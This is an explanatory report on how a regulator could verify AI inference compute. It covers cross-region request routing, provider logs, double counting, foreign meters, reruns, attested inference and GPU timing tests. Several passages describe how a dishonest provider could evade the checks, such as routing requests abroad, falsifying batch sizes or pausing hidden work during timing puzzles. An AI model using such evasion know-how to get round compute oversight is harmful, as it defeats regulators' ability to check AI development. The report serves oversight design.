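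## What happens when requests are routed between regions and companies?

A data centre's power meter measures the electricity used by everything that runs there, including requests from people on another continent. Routing therefore doesn't affect checks on one site's compute, but it makes claims about a company, a model or a single task much harder to check, because the work may be spread across several countries and companies' equipment.

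### Why requests move

Cloud providers route requests between regions mainly to use spare capacity. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells access to models from Anthropic and other developers through Bedrock. AWS divides its data centres into regions, such as London or Frankfurt, and Bedrock can send a request to whichever region has room. AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* lists user traffic, demand and resource use as the factors in that choice. Google Cloud likewise tells customers that its worldwide option reduces the errors they get when a region runs out of capacity.

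Customers usually pay less if they let the provider choose where their requests run. According to AWS's *Global cross-Region inference*, worldwide routing costs about 10% less per token than routing within one part of the world. Anthropic's *Data residency* says that customers who restrict newer Claude models to the United States pay 1.1 times the standard price.

Providers have a reason to handle requests close to the customer, since distance adds delay, but delay matters less for agents. An extra tenth of a second on each of 100 model calls adds only ten seconds to a coding job that takes half an hour. A provider might also prefer sites where electricity is cheap or plentiful, although AWS doesn't mention this as a factor.

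Data-residency rules limit where requests can go. AWS's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes an organisation that wanted its engineers' coding agent to use only models running in London. Bedrock's EU option could send a request from London to Frankfurt, Ireland or Paris, so the organisation had to set up a London-only profile and use older models that AWS offered there.

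### What the logs show

When AWS Bedrock routes a request to another region, it keeps the log entry in the source region, the one the customer called. The entry's inferenceRegion field shows where AWS processed the request. The price also depends on the source region, so the bill doesn't reliably show where that happened.

A verifier could easily check the wrong field in the logs. AWS advises customers who need London-only processing to confirm that every log entry lists London as its region. This check works for those customers because their settings already exclude other regions. With cross-region routing, it would probably pass even if the inference had run in Frankfurt, because the request would still be logged in London.

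The logs also have gaps. AWS's default event history goes back only 90 days, according to its guidance for Swiss customers, so a verifier could check an annual report only if the customer had stored the entries for longer. Bedrock's newer interface, Mantle, logs model calls only if the customer turns logging on and pays for it. The sample entry in AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* includes the account, time, region and model, but not the number of tokens or the chip.

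Anthropic's service has a setting called inference_geo with two values, "us" and "global". The default is "global", which lets a request run anywhere Anthropic has capacity. The *Usage and Cost API* lets customers break down their token use by this setting and by minute, hour or day, with cached and uncached input counted separately. These counts are useful for estimating compute, but "global" doesn't identify a country, so a customer with a billion "global" tokens can't tell from the report whether all or none of them ran in the United States.

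Google offers three levels of control over where a request is processed, depending on the endpoint (the address to which software sends requests). A request to the global endpoint can run in any Google Cloud location. A multi-region endpoint keeps processing within the United States or the European Union. An endpoint named after a single region does not necessarily keep processing in that region. For example, Google Cloud promises only that a request to its Iowa region will be processed somewhere in the United States.

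Google's optional request logs have no field for the processing site or the chip, and customers can choose to log only a sample of their requests. For Claude models, Google Cloud supports this logging only on regional endpoints, so requests that could have run anywhere in the world have no such log.

| Service | Where a request can run | What the customer can learn about its location |
|---|---|---|
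| Bedrock, geographic routing | Several regions in one part of the world | The region that processed it |
| Bedrock, global routing | Any supported commercial region | The region that processed it |
| Anthropic, "us" | The United States | The country |
| Anthropic, "global" | Anywhere Anthropic has capacity | Only that the request was "global" |
| Google, regional endpoint | The wider country or, for some models, the EU | The country or the EU |
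| Google, global endpoint | Any Google Cloud location | Nothing more specific |

Even the best of these records identifies only the region, which may contain many buildings and several generations of chips that use different amounts of energy per operation. The providers presumably have better internal records, like the ones Google used in its study of Gemini prompts, and a verifier would want access to those rather than the customer's logs.

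### Following one task

Suppose a programmer in London asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent belongs to a small software company, which uses a Claude model through Bedrock's EU routing. Bedrock runs 60 of the model calls in Frankfurt and 40 in Ireland. The agent runs the tests on servers rented from a third company, then asks Google's Gemini to review the fix, using the global endpoint. With invented energy figures, and assuming that everyone has agreed how to divide the energy of shared batches, the task looks like this:

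| Part of the task | Energy | Whose meter records it | Who knows where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 Claude calls | 300 kJ | AWS's in Frankfurt | AWS, and the software company from its log |
| 40 Claude calls | 200 kJ | AWS's in Ireland | AWS, and the software company from its log |
| Test runs | 150 kJ | The server company's | The server company |
| 10 Gemini calls | 100 kJ | Google's, at an unknown site | Google |

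The task used 600 kilojoules for inference and 150 for running tests. The meters in London recorded only the trivial amount of energy used to receive and forward the requests. A verifier who compared those readings with the London log of 100 model calls might conclude that the log was false.

The work done by an agent's tools is easy to lose track of. Anthropic can also run an agent's code on its own service, but it leaves code execution out of its token reports and shows it only as a cost. A setting other than inference_geo determines where that code runs. Anthropic also warns that connected services such as Slack or Google Drive process data on their own infrastructure, possibly outside the United States, even when the customer has chosen US-only inference.

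Sending text between sites uses very little energy. *Where Should Agents Live?* calculates that passing text between agents accounts for less than 0.25% of a task's energy. Reading a 2,700-token message would take the receiving model about 496 times as much energy as a 5G network would use to carry it. These figures are modelled, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor before a verifier needed to account for the network's energy use.

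Processing the input can take a lot of computation after a move, because the new site may not have the cached results. If the agent's 61st call moves to Ireland and its cache stays in Frankfurt, the Irish chips have to process the whole history again. By Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues' estimate for a small model, a typical Copilot call would then use about 2.7 times as much energy. So routing can change both where a task runs and how much computation it needs, which gives a provider good reason to keep a task in one region. Gemini has to process its input from scratch in any case, because one model can't use another's cached results.

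### How the same work can count twice

Several companies could reasonably report the compute in this example. AWS ran the Claude calls, Anthropic developed the model, and the software company bought the calls for its product. If all three report them, and Google reports its own part, the total is:

500 (AWS) + 500 (Anthropic) + 600 (the software company) + 100 (Google) = 1,700 kJ

That is nearly three times the true 600 kilojoules. The energy could also be undercounted. AWS might leave out the Claude calls because the model is Anthropic's, while Anthropic might leave them out because the chips are AWS's. If the software company doesn't report either, the total includes only Google's 100 kilojoules.

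Sharing logs between companies can also cause double counting. When a customer uses certain advanced Claude models through Google, Google Cloud can share the prompts and responses with Anthropic so that Anthropic can look for misuse. The same call may then appear in both companies' records, and a verifier who combined them would count it twice unless the entries had a common identifier.

But two identical entries can describe separate work. Google Cloud asks customers not to send a request to a global and a regional endpoint at the same time, which suggests that some do. Both endpoints then process the request and use electricity, so a verifier who deleted the apparent duplicate would miss half the computation.

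### Adding up the sites

To get a provider's total, the verifier has to convert each site's energy separately and add the results:

C = Σ (Eᵢ − E₀ᵢ) / rᵢ

Here i marks the site, and the other symbols mean the same as for a single site. The verifier has to calculate each site's operations separately, because dividing the combined energy by a simple average of the sites' energy per operation can give the wrong total. Suppose two sites each use 10 gigawatt-hours on computing. One uses 1 picojoule per operation, and the other uses 5 because it has older chips and smaller batches. They perform about 3.6 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁴ operations, for a total of 4.3 × 10²⁵. Dividing the combined 20 gigawatt-hours by the average of 3 picojoules gives only 2.4 × 10²⁵, which is 44% too low.

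Moving work between the sites also changes how much energy the same computation uses. At these rates, 10²⁵ operations would take 2.8 gigawatt-hours at the newer site and 13.9 at the older one. A verifier who knew only the provider's total energy use might mistake a move to the older site for a large increase in compute. The verifier therefore needs to know which chips each site has, how efficiently they ran, and how much work moved between sites.

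The reports must also cover the same period. Suppose one site reports by calendar year and another from April to March. A workload using 2 gigawatt-hours a month runs at the second site from January to March 2027, then moves to the first. If the verifier adds the first site's report for 2027 to the second site's report for the year starting in April 2027, the total omits the 6 gigawatt-hours the workload used in its first three months. Monthly figures would avoid this. Time zones cause a much smaller problem. AWS's sample log entry uses Coordinated Universal Time and an electricity bill normally follows local time, but most of the mismatch cancels out over a month.

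### Who should report?

The developer knows how many operations its model needs for each token, but may not know how often other companies run it. Google Cloud, for example, hosts open models from DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba and others. The data center's operator has the power meter, but may only rent out space and not know which models its tenants use.

The company that serves the model is the best one to report the computation, because it has the token records and knows which machines ran the work. In the coding example, AWS would report 500 kilojoules' worth of computation and Google 100, which gives the correct total. The software company wouldn't report anything, since it ran no models itself.

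This rule still needs a careful definition of serving. Anthropic distinguishes between Claude models on Google Cloud that it manages and those Google manages. The same model could therefore run in Google's data centres under two different operators, and a regulator would have to say which one reports in each case.

To help the verifier check the serving company's declaration, the developer could supply the number of operations per token, and the building's operator could supply the metered energy. Neither figure would be added to the total. *Beyond Training* points out that the developer, the company deploying a model and the user are often separate parties at inference, and draws on earlier work that treats cloud companies as record-keepers and verifiers. If a cloud company sells its own models, someone else would need to do the verifying.

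### Meters in other countries

A regulator may have authority over a provider but not over the meters that record the electricity its inference uses. AWS's *Regional availability by models* shows that customers can call Claude Haiku 5.5 with global routing from 33 commercial regions in 26 countries and territories. No commercial region lets customers keep requests to this model within that region, and in 15 of the 33, including Seoul, Mumbai and São Paulo, global routing is the only choice. A South Korean regulator could require AWS to declare all the requests it accepts in Seoul, but the electricity used to process them might be metered in Ohio or Sweden.

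The AWS list shows where requests can enter, but many of those places may lack the chips to run them. Google's processing commitments are better evidence of where the hardware is, since a company can't promise to run a model within a country unless it has suitable chips there. Outside the United States and the EU, Google Cloud lists these commitments for Brazil, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. A regulator in any other country would probably have to rely on foreign meters for most of its citizens' use of Google's models.

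The regulator could require foreign meter readings as a condition of doing business, which might be enough to find honest mistakes. But it couldn't inspect the wiring, test the meter or install its own without permission from the building's owner and, in practice, the host government. National energy reporting doesn't solve this, because the EU's database covers only data centres in the EU and the proposed American survey covers only those in the United States.

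A regulator could instead require providers to process its residents' requests within the country. This is technically possible for some services. AWS offers single-region processing of Claude Opus 5.5 in Northern Virginia, London and Melbourne, and OpenAI promises eligible ChatGPT customers that GPUs in a chosen region will process their content. The requirement would probably raise prices and make shortages more common. It would also let the regulator measure only domestic use, which wouldn't show whether a provider had passed a worldwide limit.

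Counting only computation within the country would be worse, because a provider could stay under the limit by sending requests abroad. Because global routing is the default, this could happen unintentionally.

International cooperation would give the verifier better access. *Beyond Training* suggests that countries could set up shared certification bodies and recognise each other's checks. An Irish inspector could then seal and test the meters in Ireland and send the monthly readings to the other countries. But *Beyond Training* rates none of its 20 mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state that is itself running the models. A host government that wanted to protect a national AI company could also falsify the readings it passed on.

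Countries outside the agreement would be a weak point even if every member country were honest. A provider could move its ordinary customers' requests to a site in such a country and use the freed chips at its metered sites for undeclared work. The metered energy might hardly change, so the verifier could detect the switch only if it knew how many requests had been moved.

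## What other evidence would a meter need beside it?

Researchers have already suggested how a regulator could check a declared figure for training compute against other estimates. Erben and colleagues, writing for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, would ask the developer for two. The first comes from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × top speed × running time × utilisation

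Utilisation is the chips' actual speed as a share of their top speed. The second estimate comes from the model's size and the amount of training data, counting six operations per active parameter per token. The regulator could make a third estimate from the energy used, which indicates how many hours the chips ran.

Honest estimates from hardware and from model size usually agree. In earlier work that Erben and colleagues cite, the two estimates differed by at most a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some of the inputs. Only a gap of more than a factor of ten counts as implausible. That limit is generous, since a developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations could report 9 × 10²⁴, just under the EU's threshold, and the gap would still count as plausible. Erben and colleagues also accept that the comparison wouldn't detect fraud, because a developer that falsifies one figure can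 adjust the others to match.

Their study leaves out inference, and its margins don't transfer to it. Utilisation in language model training is typically between 20% and 60%, a much narrower range than for AI work in general. A training run also uses one model and a fixed set of data, while a provider runs many models over a month, with a cache that works better on some days than others. Energy per operation also varies, and it differed about 32-fold between workloads on Luo and colleagues' server. Two honest estimates of inference compute could therefore differ by far more than those margins, and the verifier needs records that explain the gap.

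### Records that already exist

The easiest evidence to add is the provider's token log. According to *Beyond Training*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS all report token counts for each request, including cached and reasoning tokens. A verifier who knows the size of each model can convert these counts into operations. Customers receive the same counts, so the verifier could ask a random sample of customers for their copies and check whether any of their calls are missing from the provider's log.

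Heim and colleagues point out that if the provider rents its chips, the cloud operator knows how many chips the provider rented and for how long. A European regulator may have trouble getting those records, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest that the provider could voluntarily ask its cloud operator for the records to prove that it complied.

If a provider owns its data centres, the verifier can't get information from a landlord and would need an inventory of the provider's chips. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. This would show the most that each site could compute, and might reveal a site with no meter. Chips sold before the scheme began would be hard to trace. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, set a simpler requirement, a report on any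 cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s.

### Did the declared work run?

The verifier can rerun a random sample of logged calls on chips it trusts and compare the outputs. The sample can be quite small. If a share f of the logged calls is false, the chance that n reruns include at least one false call is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the provider had invented 40% of its calls, ten reruns would include a false one more than 99% of the time. If it had invented 1%, the verifier would need about 500 reruns to have the same chance of including one.

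The provider has to commit to its log before it learns which calls the verifier will check. Otherwise, it could compute those answers afterwards. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier choose from cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that don't reveal the records' contents. The verifier should also look for duplicates, because a provider could compute one answer and log it many times.

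Rerunning a request doesn't always reproduce the original output, even when the provider is honest. Models often pick the next token partly at random, rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and some mixture-of-experts models handle a request differently depending on what else is in the batch. Baker and colleagues propose to address these problems by, respectively, recording the random seed, doing the arithmetic in integers, and rerunning the whole batch. They think exact replication is feasible, although some providers would have to change how they run their models. Rerunning whole batches would also let the verifier measure the energy each one uses.

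Attested inference could replace many of these reruns. The model runs in a protected part of the hardware, which signs a record of the model and code used. *Beyond Training* estimates that this is two or three years away. Google and NVIDIA already sell the underlying technology, but none of the four providers offers attestation through its model interface. With provable inference, the provider would attach a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the answer, so nobody would need to trust the chip. Researchers have done this for small models, but proofs for the largest models take far too much time and computation to be commercially practical.

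Baker and colleagues are wary of relying on security features inside AI chips, because researchers have often broken similar ones. Fixing a hardware flaw could also mean replacing the chips, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Reruns and proofs can confirm the calls in the log, but they don't show that the log is complete.

### Was there anything else?

The most direct way to measure compute use would be a counter on the chip that adds up every operation and signs the total. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could report how much compute they had used in a form outsiders could verify, without exposing the owner's code or data. Designers would have to protect the mechanism against skilled attackers, possibly including governments, and adding it to commercial chips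 could take years.

Current chips don't keep a tamper-evident log that could be checked against the meter. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that even the H100 lacks one, and that whoever controls the server can reset or forge the chip's counters.

Their alternative is to send the GPU a puzzle and time the answer. Each puzzle includes a random element, so nobody can solve it in advance. One kind requires a huge parallel search, another requires a long chain of steps that must run in order, and a third requires large matrix multiplications. A memory test times access to data that should fit in the GPU's own memory. If the chip is slower than expected, something else may be using it.

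These tests might be useful for checking spare machines. If a provider says it is keeping 2,000 GPUs idle in reserve, the verifier could send them puzzles at random times. But the provider might be able to pause any hidden work whenever a puzzle arrived, and the verifier would have to subtract the energy the puzzles use from the meter reading. Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs.

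Inspectors can look for things that meter readings can't show, such as hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. Employees may also know about hidden work, since large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant staff regularly visit an office the verifier controls. If every visit is the same length, managers can't easily tell who reported something. Employees could also check the parts of the declaration that cover their own work.

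The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, so whistleblowing already has legal support. A data centre engineer might know that a cluster trained a model at night, but probably not how many operations the training took. A small, loyal team could still keep the training secret.

| Evidence | What it could settle | Who must cooperate | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
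| Token and cache logs | Declared operations, if model sizes are known | Provider | Yes |
| Cloud operator's records | How many chips the provider rented, and for how long | Cloud operator | Yes |
| Chip inventory | The most each site could compute | Chip makers and owners | Proposed |
| Reruns of sample calls | Whether logged calls took place as described | Provider | Methods exist, but need development |
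| Attested inference | Which model produced an answer | Provider and chip maker | Partly |
| Provable inference | Which model produced an answer, without trusting the chip | Provider | For small models |
| Signed on-chip counter | Total operations | Chip maker | No |
| Timing and memory tests | Whether a chip was as free as the provider said | Provider | In research |
| Inspectors | Wiring, power supplies and chip numbers | Site owner and host government | In other fields |
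| Whistleblowers | Whether staff know of hidden work | Employees | Yes |

### Why energy monitoring has the lowest rating

*Beyond Training* rates 20 mechanisms for governing models in use. Fifteen are "currently deployable", meaning that a major provider already has the underlying technology in production. These include token accounting and separate accounting for cached and reasoning tokens. Two more could be ready in two or three years, and another two need perhaps five to ten years of research. Only one, monitoring power and cost for each request, is "speculative".

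The author, Samar Ansari, found no provider that offered energy figures for individual requests in documentation saved in May 2026, and little academic work on using such figures for governance. But the meters exist, and Ansari attributes the lack of figures to the providers' product decisions, so the rating for energy figures looks a little harsh. Recording which parts of a mixture-of-experts model handle each request is rated near-term, even though providers also have that data and don't offer it. Luo and colleagues' methods for dividing a batch's energy among its requests also supply some of the missing research.

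Ansari thinks the rating could rise to near-term within two years if European energy reporting pressures providers. That may be optimistic, because under current European rules data centres report annual site totals, which an operator can supply without measuring individual requests. A verifier checking a whole site's compute doesn't need per-request energy data either, so the low rating matters mainly for claims about particular customers or models.

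A mechanism rated "deployable" may still fail against a dishonest provider, especially a powerful state. Ansari judges energy monitoring inadequate against every adversary to which it applies. The ratings also depend on judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two.

### Reconciling one month at one site

Suppose the site whose servers used 10 gigawatt-hours in a month provides its token log. The log lists 10¹³ freshly computed tokens, meaning all the output plus any input that didn't come from the cache. The model has 100 billion active parameters, so the usual formula gives

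2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁴ operations

The site's 20,000 A100s could do at most 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in the month. They would do between 3 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ at the 20% to 60% utilisation typical of training. The energy-based range for 16-bit matrix work is higher, from 9 × 10²⁴ to 1.9 × 10²⁵.

The log's figure is between 4.5 and 9.5 times lower than the estimate based on energy use. For a training run, that gap would be well outside the factor of two Erben and colleagues report, though not quite large enough for them to call it implausible. For inference, the gap could easily have an innocent explanation, because the log implies average utilisation of about 12%, which is plausible for chips that spend most of their time generating text.

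| Possible explanation | Record that would help test it |
|---|---|
| The chips generated text in small batches | Batch sizes, with prefill and decode listed separately |
| Many chips were idle | Chip inventory and frequent power readings |
| New tokens followed long histories, so attention added operations | History lengths and the model's design |
| The model processed draft tokens it then rejected, or calls failed | Counts of all tokens processed, including unbilled ones |
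| The chips used a longer number format | Software settings, checked with reruns |
| The provider ran a larger model than it declared | Reruns or attested inference |
| The servers also trained or tested models | Job records and the pattern of power draw |
| The provider left calls out of the log | Customers' copies and interviews with staff |

Attention alone could double the operation count. Suppose the model has 80 layers and a width of 10,000, and each new token follows 68,000 earlier ones, as in a typical Copilot call. Attention then takes about 2.2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, slightly more than the weights do. The true total would be about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, with the same number of tokens in the log.

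The verifier can also work out how much of the energy each record accounts for. The site's GPUs used about 2 × 10¹³ joules. Suppose, with invented figures, that the log contains 6 × 10¹² input tokens and 4 × 10¹² output tokens, the chips generated text for 12 requests at a time, and an idle card draws 80 watts.

| Evidence so far | Energy explained | Share of the GPUs' energy |
|---|---|---|
| Token log, at the highest 16-bit rate | 4.4 × 10¹² J | 22% |
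| Chip inventory, which adds idle power | 8.5 × 10¹² J | 43% |
| Batch sizes, which give a separate rate for decode | 1.4 × 10¹³ J | 72% |
| Reruns of sample batches on a metered machine | 1.7 × 10¹³ J | 85% |

The batch sizes make the largest difference after the log itself. With 12 requests in a batch, decode takes about 9.5 picojoules per operation, compared with the 2.19 the verifier first assumed. The rerun result is invented too, but reruns at the right clock speed would probably account for more of the energy, because the decode estimate leaves out on-chip memory and the energy used to fetch long histories.

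The remaining 15% is 3 × 10¹² joules. At the 2.53 picojoules that Kimpson and colleagues measured for an extra operation in a real model's layers, that energy would be enough for 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 60% of everything the provider declared. A fairly small gap in energy can correspond to a lot of undeclared work because the declared decode uses so much energy per operation. The verifier would need to find out what else the chips did, so job records and staff interviews would be more useful than further detail about the declared calls.

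A dishonest provider could also lie about the batch sizes. If the chips really handled 24 requests at a time, decode would take about 4 × 10¹² joules instead of the 7.6 × 10¹² the verifier allowed for. The difference could power another 1.4 × 10²⁴ undeclared operations. Rerunning a batch might expose the lie if the provider uses a mixture-of-experts model whose answers depend on the rest of the batch. With other models, the outputs might match even if the declared batch size was false.

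### Secrets, privacy and small firms

By this point the provider has disclosed its model's size and design, its batch sizes and how many chips it has. A competitor could use this information to estimate the provider's costs or copy its methods. Erben and colleagues prefer hardware-based estimates for training partly because these estimates reveal less about the model. For inference, an honest provider may need to disclose the sensitive details to explain its energy use.

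Baker and colleagues suggest doing the calculations on a separate cluster of computers. The verifier would supply and secure the machines, while the provider would control what information left the building. The verifier might then learn only whether the provider had passed. Somebody would still have to build these clusters and persuade both sides to trust them.

Reruns also require the provider to keep users' prompts, which may contain medical or government secrets. Some providers let customers choose to have nothing stored. *Beyond Training* argues that monitoring individual queries is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and it isn't clear how much of this monitoring privacy law would allow. Token counts without the text are much less intrusive.

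Baker and colleagues estimate that storing prompts would cost only roughly 0.01% as much as running the model. They suggest keeping prompts for only a few days, storing just a random sample, or letting large customers keep their own. Small customers could confirm their use without stored prompts, but they might not notice if the provider had used a somewhat smaller model than it claimed. The verifier would also have to check that a sample of these customers really existed.

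Even the basic records would burden small providers. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. A rule that applied only above 10²⁵ operations a year could exempt any company with fewer than about 1,000 A100s or 300 H100s, because those chips couldn't reach the limit even at their top 16-bit speed. A large provider might divide its work among several exempt companies, so the verifier would still need to know who owned the chips.
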